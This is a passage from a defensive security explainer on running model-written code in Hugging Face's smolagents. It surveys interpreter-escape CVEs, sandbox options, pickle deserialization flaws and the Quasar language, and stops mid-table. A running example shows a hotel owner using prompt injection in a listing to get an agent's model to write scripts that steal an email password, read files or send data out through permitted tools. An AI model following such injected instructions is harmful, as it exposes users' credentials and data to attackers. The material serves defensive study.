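Hugging Face acknowledged from the start that the interpreter had weaknesses, but its early guide presented a remote sandbox as an option for people who wanted to be "extra cautious". By version 1.9.2, it described local execution as inherently risky and isolation as the only secure way to run model-written code.

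Through these changes, the guide kept its statement about never having seen any damage. That statement is weak evidence of security, because Hugging Face didn't say how many runs it covered or whether anyone had tried to attack the interpreter. Normal use shows how the interpreter handles ordinary mistakes, but not how it handles the unusual cases an attacker would look for.

In its 2025 guide, Hugging Face also underestimated who could attack. It listed prompt injection among the risks, but then wrote that the malicious code in its examples would require a supply chain attack, in which someone tampers with the model itself. A hotel owner can instead use prompt injection to get an ordinary model to write the code, as in the attack that OSV's entry describes.

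The README *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) advised against using the interpreter for untrusted code, but the class reference for the same version described it as suitable for that purpose. Hugging Face corrected the class reference in 1.26.0 and now directs developers to remote executors, which run the code outside the host process.

The first example in the 1.26.0 README still creates an agent with a web search tool and doesn't choose a sandbox. According to the 2025 guide, such an agent ran its code in the local interpreter by default. If that default hasn't changed, a developer who copies the example gets an agent that reads untrusted text from the web and runs its code in the local interpreter, despite the README's warning about it.

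### What it is still good for

The interpreter is still useful against accidents, because a model that isn't under an attacker's influence has no reason to look for a way around the rules. The interpreter stops infinite loops and responds to an attempt to import `os` with an error listing the modules the model can use. Hugging Face considered the risk of harmful mistakes low, but said that models had sometimes tried to run potentially dangerous code while attempting to help.

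This protection weakens as the developer permits more modules. The security company NCC Group considers the import limit one of the interpreter's main safeguards and advises against widening it. Its *Autonomous AI Agents* recommends that developers limit agent-written Python to things like calling tools, logic, arithmetic and handling text, and that they write specific, constrained tools for databases and the internet. The hotel script already follows this advice, but an agent that trains statistical models, like the one in the CodeAct paper, can't.

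Even a harmless-looking package can cause trouble. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, a library for editing images. If the developer permits it, a script can save thousands of images and fill the disk, and no rule stops it, because saving images is what the library is for. (The example in the guide wouldn't actually fill anything. Its code omits the letter that tells Python to insert a number in each file name, so it would overwrite the same file 10,000 times.)

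The interpreter also can't catch mistakes that don't break its rules. If the model confuses two currencies and emails the user that the most expensive hotel is the cheapest, the interpreter still runs the script because every operation in it is permitted.

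## How have restricted interpreters been bypassed?

Security researchers have found several ways for a script to get past the smolagents interpreter and run with the permissions of the host process. Hugging Face fixed two of these flaws in 2025, but as of late 2026 the public databases listed no fix for the one flaw published since then. Even when the interpreter works as intended, developers can create an opening by allowing a library that reads files or uses the network.

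Most published flaws get a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that different databases can refer to the same one. Databases also publish severity scores from 0 to 10. They calculate these with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage it could do. These CVE records concern the smolagents interpreter:

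| Record | Cause | Affected versions | Fixed in | Published | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | Permitted modules lead to forbidden ones | All before 1.17.0 | 1.17.0 | July 27, 2025 | 7.6 and 9.9 |
| CVE-2025-9959 | Incomplete checks on special attributes | All before 1.21.0 | 1.21.0 | September 3, 2025 | 7.6 |
| CVE-2026-2654 | An approved library can contact any address | All up to at least 1.24.0 | None listed | February 18, 2026 | 2.1 to 9.8 |
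| CVE-2026-4963 | Incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959 | 1.25.0.dev0, a development version | None listed | March 27, 2026 | 2.1 to 10.0 |

### Permitted modules that lead to forbidden ones

CVE-2025-5120 let an attacker use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host, according to *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The attack bypassed both the interpreter's static checks, which examine the code itself, and its dynamic checks, which examine what the code does as it runs.

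The hotel script imports nothing, so this flaw doesn't affect its normal operation. But if the owner of H07 gets the model to write a different script, that script could read the email password from the host process while importing only modules on the allowlist.

According to NVD's description, the flaw was identified in version 1.14.0 and fixed in 1.17.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) lists 28 affected releases, from 0.1.0 to 1.16.1. A developer who read only NVD's description could wrongly conclude that releases before 1.14.0 were safe.

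Version 1.17.0 fixed this flaw without changing the interpreter's basic design, so scripts still receive real Python modules.

### Incomplete checks on special attributes

Before version 1.21.0, the interpreter did not fully check special attributes. The record for CVE-2025-9959 describes an attack that relies on prompt injection, so the owner of H07 could attempt it.

Thirty-eight days after CVE-2025-5120 became public, JFrog, a software company that also researches security flaws, published CVE-2025-9959. Developers who had upgraded to 1.17.0 because of the earlier flaw were still vulnerable to the new one, as were users of the next three releases.

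Hugging Face announced that version 1.21.0 blocked "dunder calls", which are calls to special methods. In the same announcement, the company described the interpreter as "not fully isolated" and told developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code.

A single list may not include every flaw. In late May 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* had five entries but did not include CVE-2025-9959. Two of the five concern other parts of smolagents, a remote executor and a function for searching web pages.

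### An incomplete fix

Python often calls special methods that the code doesn't name. For example, a `with` block calls one method when it starts and another when it ends, and `total += price` can call a method that updates `total`. The smolagents interpreter has to make these calls for the script. If it blocks the script from calling a method by name but calls that method itself without a check, an attacker may still be able to use it.

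CVE-2026-4963 appears to be a flaw of this kind. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, classifies it as an incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959 that allows code injection. The entry lists three of the interpreter's functions, which handle in-place updates, function calls and `with` blocks. It doesn't explain the mechanism in detail, but the list is consistent with a check that the interpreter applies in some places and omits in others.

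Hugging Face's interpreter has to support the affected features and apply the same rules in each of them, because scripts depend on them. The hotel script calls a function on almost every line, and many ordinary scripts add up totals with `+=`.

It isn't clear whether Hugging Face has fixed the flaw. GCVE listed no patch in October 2026, and *CVE-2026-4963*, an entry by the security company Kodem, lists no fixed version. Both describe the flaw only in versions up to 1.25.0.dev0, which preceded the May 2026 release of 1.25.0, so they don't establish whether 1.25.0 and 1.26.0 are vulnerable. A scanner that relies on these version numbers wouldn't warn a developer about 1.26.0, even if the flaw is still there.

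In late May 2026, *smolagents@1.26.0*, an entry by the security company Snyk, listed a code injection flaw in the local interpreter that affects every version from 1.21.0 onward, with no fix. Version 1.21.0 is the release that fixed CVE-2025-9959, which suggests that the flaw could be CVE-2026-4963. Snyk gives no CVE number, though, so it could be a separate flaw.

Together, these records imply that every release of smolagents up to 1.26.0 has at least one published escape from its interpreter. CVE-2025-9959 covers the versions before 1.21.0, and Snyk's entry covers the rest. Databases often mark a range of versions as affected without testing each one, so some releases may be exceptions.

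As of November 2026, CVE-2026-4963 seems to be the most recent flaw in the interpreter with its own CVE number. Some later entries cover flaws that already had CVE numbers. OSV's PYSEC-2026-542, from June 2026, describes CVE-2025-5120, and its *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026), from July, describes CVE-2026-2654.

### Libraries the developer approved

Suppose the hotel agent's developer permits `requests`, a Python library for contacting web services, so that scripts can look up exchange rates. The interpreter doesn't limit which addresses scripts can contact through `requests`. If H07's owner gets the model to write a malicious script, that script can send him data or contact private services that trust the agent's machine.

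This is the problem behind CVE-2026-2654, which is listed as server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests the attacker chooses. Miggo, a security company, describes it as a weakness in the design rather than a mistake in one line of code. On a cloud server, the attacker may be able to reach a service that issues temporary credentials and use them to access other parts of the developer's cloud account.

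The flaw affects only agents whose developers have approved `requests`, which isn't among the 11 modules permitted by default. Without `requests`, a script can still use the network through the agent's tools, but only in the ways those tools allow. A currency tool that contacts a single exchange-rate service would let the hotel agent do its job without giving its scripts general network access.

Hugging Face hasn't released a version that closes this gap, according to Snyk's entry for 1.26.0. One possible fix would be to let developers list the addresses a script may contact. The interpreter would need to enforce that list on every approved library that uses the network, even if networking is only a side feature.

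Some developers may approve `requests` without realizing what they are allowing. An example in Hugging Face's early safety guide includes `requests` in the approved imports of an agent that visits web pages. This is reasonable there because the agent's code runs in a remote sandbox, where the list specifies which packages to install. With the local interpreter, the same list determines which packages scripts may load in the host process. A developer who copied the example and removed the remote option would give scripts on their own machine network access.

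Data analysis libraries carry a similar risk. In July 2025, Ben Williams of NCC Group examined an agent from Hugging Face's online course, which had more than 100,000 registered users. The agent was allowed to import six extra modules, including `pandas` and `numpy`. Both libraries can read and write files because analysts often need to load and save datasets. The course didn't warn students about this.

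Williams created an agent with the same approved modules and no tools. He asked it to read program files on the machine and to create a new one, using only `json`, `pandas` or `numpy`. The agent read and wrote files, though not on every attempt. An attacker who could do the same might read passwords stored in files or overwrite the agent's own program. The altered program would run without the interpreter's restrictions the next time someone started the agent.

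The test shows what the interpreter allows, but not how often a real attack would succeed. Williams gave the agent his instructions as its user, whereas a hotel owner would have to get the model to follow instructions in a listing. He also doesn't report a success rate. His test code uses GPT-4o mini or a small Qwen model, and newer models might be better at writing the code or more likely to refuse.

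The course's agent also managed a second agent that searched the web, so text written by strangers could reach it. Upgrading smolagents wouldn't have solved the problem, because the interpreter allowed only what its configuration permitted. NCC Group considers containers or remote execution essential for agents in production and recommends using the local interpreter only during development.

### Similar failures in other frameworks

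LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, had a similar series of flaws in PALChain, a feature based on the PAL research mentioned at the beginning. PALChain had a model write Python to solve a problem, checked the code for forbidden operations and then ran it. According to the public CVE records, attackers could run arbitrary code in LangChain versions before 0.0.236 (CVE-2023-36258), bypass the fix in versions before 0.0.306 (CVE-2023-44467), and bypass that second fix in versions before 0.1.8 (CVE-2024-27444). The last record lists several special attributes that the check did not forbid.

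LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, had a function called `safe_eval` that was meant to evaluate model-written code safely. According to its CVE record, CVE-2024-3098 is a way around the function's restrictions and a bypass of the earlier fix for CVE-2023-39662.

PALChain and LlamaIndex both checked a script and then ran it in Python's normal interpreter, while smolagents carries out each operation itself. This gives smolagents more chances to stop a script, but its developers have still had to find and block dangerous routes one at a time.

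In March 2026, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note about several flaws in the agent framework CrewAI. One of them reportedly caused the software to fall back to unsafe local execution, so a developer may believe that code runs in an isolated environment when it actually runs on the host. Software can avoid this by refusing to run code if the chosen sandbox isn't available.

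### Why severity scores disagree

Databases give very different scores for the same flaw. The scores for CVE-2026-4963 range from 2.1 to 10.0, but they come from only two organizations. NVD produced one of them, and VulDB, the company that assigned the CVE number, produced the others using different versions of CVSS:

| Organization | CVSS version | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 3.1 | 10.0 | Critical |
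| VulDB | 2.0 | 7.5 | High |
| VulDB | 3.1 | 6.3 | Medium |
| VulDB | 4.0 | 5.3 | Medium |
| VulDB | 4.0, adjusted for known exploitation | 2.1 | Low |

The 5.3 and the 2.1 appear to come from the same assessment. The 2.1 also reflects that researchers have published code demonstrating the flaw but haven't reported attacks that use it. A developer's impression of the flaw can depend on which website they visit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the 2.1 first. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from a security company, rates the flaw medium overall but also shows the 10.

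The two scores on the 3.1 scale, 10.0 and 6.3, differ because NVD and VulDB make different assumptions:

- **User action.** VulDB assumes that a user has to do something for the attack to work, and NVD assumes that nobody does. A hotel user has to ask for a comparison that includes H07. An agent that automatically processes incoming email might not need anyone to act.
- **Damage.** VulDB assumes a limited loss of secrecy, control and availability, while NVD assumes a complete loss of all three.
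- **Scope.** NVD assumes that the attack crosses from one protected area into another, and VulDB assumes that it doesn't.

NVD's assumption about damage seems closer to the hotel agent's case, because a successful attack could expose everything in the host process, including the email password. For user action, VulDB's assumption fits better. Combining these two assumptions gives a score of 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, or 9.6 if the interpreter counts as a boundary between protected areas. Both are much higher than VulDB's 6.3 on the same scale.

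The two scores for CVE-2025-5120 differ for similar reasons. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates the vulnerability 7.6, and PYSEC-2026-542 rates it 9.9. Both scores are based on the same amount of damage, but the 9.9 is for an attack that needs no user action and crosses a security boundary, and the 7.6 is for one that needs user action and stays within the boundary.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.8 from NVD, which assumes a complete loss of secrecy, control and availability, and one of 6.3 from VulDB, which assumes that the attacker already has some access to the system. A hotel owner doesn't need that access if the model follows his instructions. Neither score shows whether a particular agent is affected. The flaw is a danger only if the developer has approved `requests`, which isn't one of the default modules.

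### Published flaws and real attacks

None of the databases cited here lists a real attack that used these flaws. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation or public demonstration of CVE-2025-9959 on the day the flaw was published. It recorded a "proof of concept" for CVE-2026-2654 and CVE-2026-4963, which means that someone had published a demonstration. It judged that attackers couldn't easily automate attacks using any of the three flaws and would gain only partial control of the affected software.

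As of May 2026, CVE-2026-4963 wasn't in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to its entry on the vulnerability tracking site OpenCVE (*CVE-2026-4963*, 2026).

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. GCVE's entries include estimates from the autumn of 2026:

| Flaw | Date of estimate | Estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days |
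|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9959 | September 22, 2026 | 0.3% |
| CVE-2026-4963 | October 15, 2026 | 0.7% |
| CVE-2026-2654 | November 15, 2026 | 0.4% |

These figures may be too low for attacks through an agent. EPSS is trained on past exploitation, and attackers probably haven't targeted agents long enough to produce much data. An attack hidden in a hotel listing would also be hard to notice, because the agent would be running model-written code as usual. A security team would have to examine what the script did, and the developer may not have kept a record.

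For an attack to succeed, the model must also read the injected text, follow it and write code that uses the flaw. NCC Group's test shows that a model may fail to do this even when its own user gives the instructions. A single attempt against one agent may therefore be much less likely to succeed than the high severity scores suggest. But an attacker who places the same text where many agents will read it needs it to work on only a few of them.

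The *huggingface / smolagents* page on huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, lists 23 reports about smolagents. Only the report behind CVE-2025-5120 earned a payment, which was $250. The site classified ten others as informative, five as not applicable, three as duplicates and three as spam, and the reporter of the remaining one closed it.

The reports that didn't earn a payment aren't necessarily wrong. The site classified one as informative, although it described escapes from the interpreter in version 1.13.0, which OSV lists as vulnerable to CVE-2025-5120. Another report, about insecure approved imports, was classified as spam. It may have contained little evidence, but NCC Group demonstrated a problem of that kind the same summer.

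### Is an escape a security flaw?

Whether an escape from the interpreter counts as a vulnerability depends on the interpreter's purpose. NVD calls the interpreter a "core security boundary" that CVE-2025-5120 undermines, but Hugging Face now states that it isn't a security sandbox. If Hugging Face is right, a script that escapes it defeats a safeguard against accidents, and developers who needed protection from attackers should have used a remote executor.

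Hugging Face has a good argument for this position. The history of Python sandboxes suggests that nobody will find every route out of such an interpreter, so a company that promised to keep attackers inside it would probably break that promise repeatedly. The warning is also more useful to developers than a series of patches, since each patch could lead them to think the remaining code is safe.

But the class reference for version 1.25.0 still called the interpreter suitable for untrusted code nearly ten months after CVE-2025-5120 was published. Developers who relied on that description had good reason to treat an escape as a security flaw. Hugging Face also fixed the 2025 flaws in new releases, as a company would fix flaws in a security feature.

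Hugging Face's response to the 2026 flaws is harder to assess. VulDB reports that it contacted the company early about both CVE-2026-2654 and CVE-2026-4963 and received no reply. Hugging Face may have regarded both reports as outside what the interpreter promises, and the records don't show whether it intends to fix the flaws.

Because the hotel agent reads listings written by strangers, its developer should assume that a script could get past the interpreter in version 1.26.0 and run the code outside the host process. Remote executors can also have flaws, such as the one reported in the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (December 2025).

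## What does an isolated sandbox solve, and what does it leave open?

An isolated sandbox enforces its limits outside Python, so a script that gets past every rule of the language still runs in an environment that doesn't contain the developer's files or the email password. How much this protects the hotel agent depends on where the developer keeps secrets, how results return to the host process, and what the agent's tools let a script do.

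### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or use the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how directly a script can reach the host's kernel.

A container, such as one made with Docker, shares the host's kernel. The Linux kernel lets programs inside the container see only their own files, users and network connections, and caps their memory and processor time. A flaw in the kernel may therefore let a script escape.

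gVisor, which Google developed, is a user-space kernel: an ordinary program that handles most of the requests a script would otherwise send to the real one. This leaves an attacker far fewer ways to trigger a flaw in the host. In exchange, scripts that make many such requests run more slowly.

Amazon's Firecracker creates microVMs, virtual machines with very little simulated hardware. Each has its own kernel, so a script that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. Beam describes Firecracker as the strongest boundary among the services it compared for running hostile code from many customers. Beam sells sandboxes built on gVisor and has no commercial reason to favor Firecracker, which makes its ranking somewhat more credible.

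WebAssembly is an instruction format that many languages can compile to. A program in this format can use only its own block of memory and the functions that the surrounding software gives it. Pyodide, a version of Python's standard interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, lets scripts use real Python objects and follow the references between them, but those references lead only to other objects inside the sandbox.

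V8 isolates work on a similar principle. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, can run many scripts in one process while keeping each script's objects in a separate area of memory. Cloudflare's Code Mode uses isolates, so its scripts are in JavaScript.

| Sandbox | What a script shares with the host | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw can expose the whole machine |
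| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, through gVisor | Slower for scripts that use files or the network heavily |
| Firecracker microVM | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | Needs hardware support for virtualization |
| WebAssembly | The process that runs the WebAssembly code | Many Python packages need special versions |
| V8 isolate | The process and the JavaScript engine | No direct support for ordinary Python |

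Package compatibility can be a serious problem with WebAssembly. Mozilla.ai's *Wasm-agents* project, which runs agents inside a web browser, supports only OpenAI's agent framework because all of that framework's dependencies worked with Pyodide. Even then, the developers had to turn off the feature that records what an agent does.

Any of these sandboxes would make the hotel owner's attack much harder. He would have to get the model to write a script that exploits a flaw in the sandbox, rather than just open a file.

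Sandboxes start quickly. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, gives start-up times of under 100 milliseconds for containers and 100 to 500 for microVMs. According to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, creating a sandbox and running code in it takes under a second. Beam reports that the coding service CodeSandbox takes about two seconds to start a microVM, while Hugging Face reports that virtual machines from the company Blaxel resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds. The last two figures aren't comparable because resuming a machine skips most of the work of starting one. These delays are small for the hotel script, which makes 61 tool calls, but they add up for an agent that starts a new sandbox for every short script.

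Reusing a sandbox avoids the startup delay but keeps whatever an earlier script left behind. Google Cloud's sandboxes can keep their memory for up to 14 days, so a function that an injected script has altered could stay in use for that long. A developer can prevent this by starting a fresh sandbox for each task.

### Only the scripts, or the whole agent

A developer also has to decide which parts of the agent to put in the sandbox. In its 2025 guide to smolagents, Hugging Face compares two arrangements.

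The simpler approach isolates only the scripts and needs a single setting, such as `executor_type="docker"`. At the start of each run, smolagents sends the agent's state to the sandbox. The host process then calls the model, sends each script to the sandbox and gets back only the output. The model's API key stays in the host process, where the scripts can't read it.

This arrangement doesn't work when one agent manages others. Suppose the hotel agent can delegate questions about neighborhoods to a second agent, which it calls from its script like any other function. The call happens inside the sandbox, and the second agent needs a model to answer. The sandbox has no key for the model's provider, so the call fails. A tool that runs inside the sandbox and needs a password fails for the same reason.

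The alternative is to run everything in the sandbox, including the agent's own software and tools. Agents can then call one another, and the whole system is isolated from the host's files. But the software needs its keys, so the developer has to put them in the sandbox too.

Hugging Face's Docker example of this arrangement limits the container to 512 megabytes of memory, half a processor core and 100 processes, and removes administrator privileges. But it also gives the container the developer's Hugging Face access token and doesn't restrict network access. The agent runs its scripts in smolagents' restricted interpreter, because the example doesn't choose another executor. A script that bypassed the interpreter could read the token and send it anywhere on the internet without escaping the container.

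LangChain, which makes an agent framework, gives the same warning about keys and adds that an attacker could copy the agent's code and prompts. It also says that developers have to rebuild the container for each update, and that the sandbox has to wake up before the agent can do anything.

A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles all the sandbox's requests, can remove some of the conflict between these arrangements. Red Hat, which studied more than 20 sandboxing products while working with NVIDIA on one called OpenShell, describes a design in which the entire agent runs in the sandbox but holds no credentials and reaches outside services only through a proxy that enforces the developer's rules.

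| What runs in the sandbox | Where the keys are | Can agents call other agents from a script? | What a malicious script can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scripts | Host process | Not in the 2025 version of smolagents | The agent's state and whatever the tools allow |
| The whole agent | Sandbox | Yes | The keys, the prompts and the agent's code |
| The whole agent, behind a proxy | Outside the sandbox | Yes, if the proxy permits model calls | The prompts, the agent's code and whatever the proxy allows |

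The proxy is extra software that the developer has to run and configure, and its rules can be wrong. For an agent as simple as the hotel agent, isolating only the scripts is enough.

### Sandboxes in agent frameworks

Smolagents 1.26.0, which Hugging Face released on May 29, 2026, was still the latest version in early September. It offers four remote executors besides the local interpreter:

| Executor | Where the scripts run | Isolation |
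|---|---|---|
| E2B | E2B's cloud service | Firecracker microVM |
| Blaxel | Blaxel's cloud service | Virtual machine |
| Modal | Modal's cloud service | gVisor |
| Docker | A machine the developer chooses | Container |

The isolation methods for E2B and Modal come from Beam's comparison.

Hugging Face added a fifth executor, based on WebAssembly, in version 1.20.0 in July 2025 and kept it for most of a year. It ran Pyodide inside Deno, a program for running JavaScript that blocks access to files and the network unless the developer grants it. The documentation grouped it with the remote executors, but it could run on the developer's own computer without Docker or a cloud account.

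The reference pages for version 1.25.0, released on May 14, 2026, still describe this executor. It is missing from the pages for 1.26.0, released 15 days later, and from the list of options in that version's README. Hugging Face gives no reason in either place. Developers who relied on it now have to choose between a container on their own machine and an outside company's cloud.

The separate PyPI package *smolagents-capsule* also runs code in a WebAssembly sandbox, but it isn't a direct replacement. Its tools execute code passed to them as text. If a `CodeAgent` used one, the script that called the tool would still run in the agent's ordinary executor, and only the code passed to the tool would run in WebAssembly. An agent that writes its actions in JSON could use the package more safely, because it would have no other way to run code.

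OpenAI added sandboxes to its agent framework, the Agents SDK, on April 15, 2026. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announces built-in support for Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. Developers can also connect their own sandbox. Developers describe the agent's workspace in a "manifest", which lists the files to copy in, the folders for results and any cloud storage to attach. The same manifest should work with different providers.

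OpenAI recommends keeping the software that runs the agent loop separate from the environment that runs the model's code, and advises developers to design agents "assuming prompt-injection and exfiltration attempts". The main security benefit, as described above, is that keys stay out of the sandbox. The separation also makes long tasks more reliable, because the SDK can save snapshots of the agent's state. If a sandbox fails or expires, the agent can continue in a new one from the last snapshot. But a snapshot taken after an injected script has run might include that script's changes, so a developer who suspects an attack should start again from a clean environment.

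OpenAI's sample code gives an agent a folder of financial figures and tells it to answer using only those files. That instruction wouldn't stop an injected script from opening other files. Only the sandbox can do that, and the sample uses a local client whose isolation OpenAI doesn't explain in its post.

A framework's sandbox support protects only the code that runs in the sandbox. CrewAI reportedly fell back to unsafe local execution, and Modal's *Best Code Execution Sandboxes for CrewAI* (2026) says an outside sandbox helps only when it replaces the framework's vulnerable built-in code execution.

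### How results can carry code back

When a script finishes, the host has to turn the reply from the sandbox back into Python objects. Python's standard library has a format for this called pickle, which can store almost any object. To allow that, a pickle can include instructions to call functions while Python rebuilds the object. Loading a pickle from an attacker can therefore run the attacker's code.

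This undermines isolation however strong the sandbox is. If the hotel owner gets a malicious script to run in a Firecracker microVM, the script can't reach the host's files. But if the script can control what the sandbox sends back, and the host loads the reply as a pickle, the owner's code runs in the host process, where the email password is.

Smolagents had this flaw (CVE-2025-14931). The official record, MITRE's *Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), confirms it and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0. In an assessment included in the record, CISA found no sign of exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. CISA had given all three interpreter flaws it assessed less serious ratings for both automation and control.

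As with the interpreter flaws, an attack through a hotel listing would be less reliable than the score implies, because it works only if the model follows the injected text.

The Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research program run by the security company Trend, reported the flaw to a bug bounty program on December 9, 2025. The bounty program rejected the report the next day as out of scope, and Hugging Face closed it as a duplicate. The researchers published their advisory on December 18 without a fix, and recommended only that people restrict use of the product. If the report was a duplicate, Hugging Face had probably heard about the problem before.

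The databases disagree about which versions are affected:

| Source | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, December 2025 | 1.22.0; others unknown | Not stated |
| GitHub, updated May 7, 2026 | All up to 1.23.0 | Not stated |
| Aikido, May 19, 2026 | 1.24.0 | 1.25.0 |
| Snyk, for version 1.26.0 | All | No fix |

*smolagents is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), from the security company Aikido, is the only one of the four to describe a fix. In version 1.25.0, the executors label each message as either safe data or a pickle, reject messages without a label and refuse pickles by default. Hugging Face's reference pages for 1.25.0 support this, listing JSON as the default format and an `allow_pickle` setting that is off by default. GitHub's *GHSA-Q9R5-6HRR-9PH7* (2025) was last updated a week before that release. Snyk's entry may be out of date, or Snyk may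 count the optional setting as a remaining flaw.

The safer default came about five months after the researchers published the flaw. A developer on version 1.24.0 who followed Hugging Face's advice to move from the local interpreter to a remote executor may have replaced one route into the host process with another.

JSON is safe to load in this respect because it can hold only simple data such as text, numbers and lists. The hotel script's price and name fit this format. If smolagents can't convert an object safely, it raises an error, so a script that builds a more complicated object has to return its contents as simple data.

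Developers can still turn pickle on for compatibility with older code. Smolagents then tries JSON first and uses pickle when that fails. Hugging Face warns developers to enable pickle only if they "fully trust the execution environment", but a developer who uses a sandbox because the scripts may be malicious can't fully trust the environment where those scripts run.

JSON doesn't make the content of a reply trustworthy, so a hotel name that a script prints can still carry instructions to the model.

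### What a script can still do from inside

The hotel script has to send an email, so the sandbox must allow that. If the owner gets the model to write a script that emails him all 30 listings, the script doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the sandbox. It calls `send_email`, as the ordinary script does, and the email service receives a valid request, so stronger isolation would not prevent this.

The sandbox also doesn't protect information the developer puts inside it. Because smolagents sends the agent's state there at the start of a run, a malicious script may find data from earlier steps. A developer can reduce the risk by giving each task its own sandbox with only the data it needs.

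**Network limits.** Hugging Face advises developers to disable network access that the agent doesn't need. The hotel script needs none if the host runs its tools, because the sandbox only has to pass tool calls to the host and receive the results. If the tools run in the sandbox, the developer can permit only the addresses of the hotel, currency and email services. This stops a script from sending data to the owner's server, but not from sending it through a permitted service, such as email or any site where strangers can open accounts and upload files.

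Smolagents can install extra packages in the sandbox, but this usually requires a connection to a public repository. The developer can install them before the agent reads any listings and then close the connection. If the sandbox runs in a company's network, private addresses need a separate rule.

**Keys outside the sandbox.** A proxy can add the email password to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the script never sees the password. LangChain reports that E2B and Runloop are working on secret vaults that address the same problem. With a proxy, a script can still misuse the email service while it runs, but an attacker's access ends when the developer shuts down the sandbox. A stolen password would let the attacker send email from their own computer for as long as the password remained valid.

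**Narrow functions.** The developer can also replace `send_email` with a function that does only what the task requires. This one runs outside the sandbox:

```python
def email_offer(hotel_id):
    hotel = get_hotel_price(hotel_id)
    euros = convert_to_eur(hotel["price"], hotel["currency"])
    send_email(to=USER_ADDRESS, subject="Cheapest hotel",
               body=f"{HOTEL_NAMES[hotel_id]}, {euros:.2f} euros")
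```

The script can now choose only a hotel. The function sends the email to the user, looks up the price itself and takes the hotel's name from the developer's records, so the hotel's owner can't put a link to a fake payment page in the name. The developer should also allow only one email per task, because a script could otherwise call the function in a loop.

The owner can still get a script to pick H07 when another hotel is cheaper. A function that compared the prices itself would prevent this, but that function would be the `email_cheapest_hotel` tool from the first section, which an agent can call in JSON without running code.

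## Can a script be checked as well as a single call?

The `email_offer` function from the previous section is easy to check because it takes only a hotel's identifier, and there are 30 valid identifiers. A developer can check any structured call against a schema and a list of permitted values in a few lines of code. This check always gives an answer, which no check can do for every Python script.

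In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The same limit applies to questions about security. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script will call `send_email`. A developer could give it a script that runs some other program, one that sends no email, and then calls `send_email` when that program finishes. The checker's answer would show whether the other program ever stops, so no such checker can exist. A real checker has to reject some harmless scripts, miss some harmful ones, or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

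Asking the user has problems too. An application that asks before every tool call would interrupt the hotel task 61 times, and most people would stop reading the requests. If it asks once before running the script, the user approves all 61 calls at once and has to understand Python to know what they are. Even then, the user may not learn the recipient of the email, because a script can take the address from a variable that has no value until the script runs. Dunkel's loss of per-tool approval, described earlier, is the same problem from the application's side.

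But an agent doesn't need a language that can express every possible program. If the language has conditions and loops over finite lists, but no open-ended loops or functions that call themselves, every script finishes as long as its tools return. A checker can follow each branch and list the tools the script might call.

The software can also pause a script at each tool call and check the actual arguments, as it would for a structured call, so it doesn't have to predict everything. The script may even provide more information about those arguments. A JSON agent copies an address out of a context that mixes the user's words with strangers' text, so a guard can't determine where the address came from. In a script, the address passes through variables, and an interpreter can record its origin.

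### Quasar

Mell, Zhang and colleagues introduced Quasar, a programming language for agents' code actions, in *QUASAR* (June 2025) and have since revised it. Quasar divides a script's work into internal code, which only calculates, and external calls, which affect something outside the program. Python doesn't separate the two, so a library function that looks like a calculation may open a file. Quasar's internal code can't use the network or even print. A script can do such things only by calling functions on a list of external ones.

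The interpreter runs a program by repeatedly replacing parts of it with simpler equivalents. It would turn the hotel script's loop into 30 copies of the loop's body, one per hotel. When all the arguments of an external call are known, the interpreter can run the call and replace it with the result. These steps can happen in different orders without changing the program's result, so Quasar can start all 30 price lookups at once.

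Language models write Quasar badly because they weren't trained on it, so they write a subset of Python that a compiler translates into Quasar. The subset includes function calls, local variables, `if` and `for`. If a script uses an unsupported feature, such as a class, the model gets an error message before any of the script runs. The smolagents interpreter, by contrast, catches forbidden operations only while a script is running.

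To group approvals, Quasar runs as much internal code as it can, collects every external call whose arguments are known, and shows them to the user together. The hotel script would need three requests:

1. The 30 price lookups, which depend on nothing else.
2. The 30 currency conversions, which need the prices.
3. The email, with its actual recipient and text.

The user would see the final address instead of a variable name. A JSON agent that makes parallel calls could group its requests the same way, so in this task Quasar restores something that ordinary scripts had lost.

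Mell and colleagues compared Quasar with ordinary Python, using programs written mostly by GPT-5. The tests used 1,000 questions about images from the GQA dataset and tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. They also used 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require an agent to search about 100 documents each.

| Test | Reduction in approval requests | Reduction in run time | Correct in Python | Correct in Quasar |
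|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 26% | 18% | 71.8% | 71.4% |
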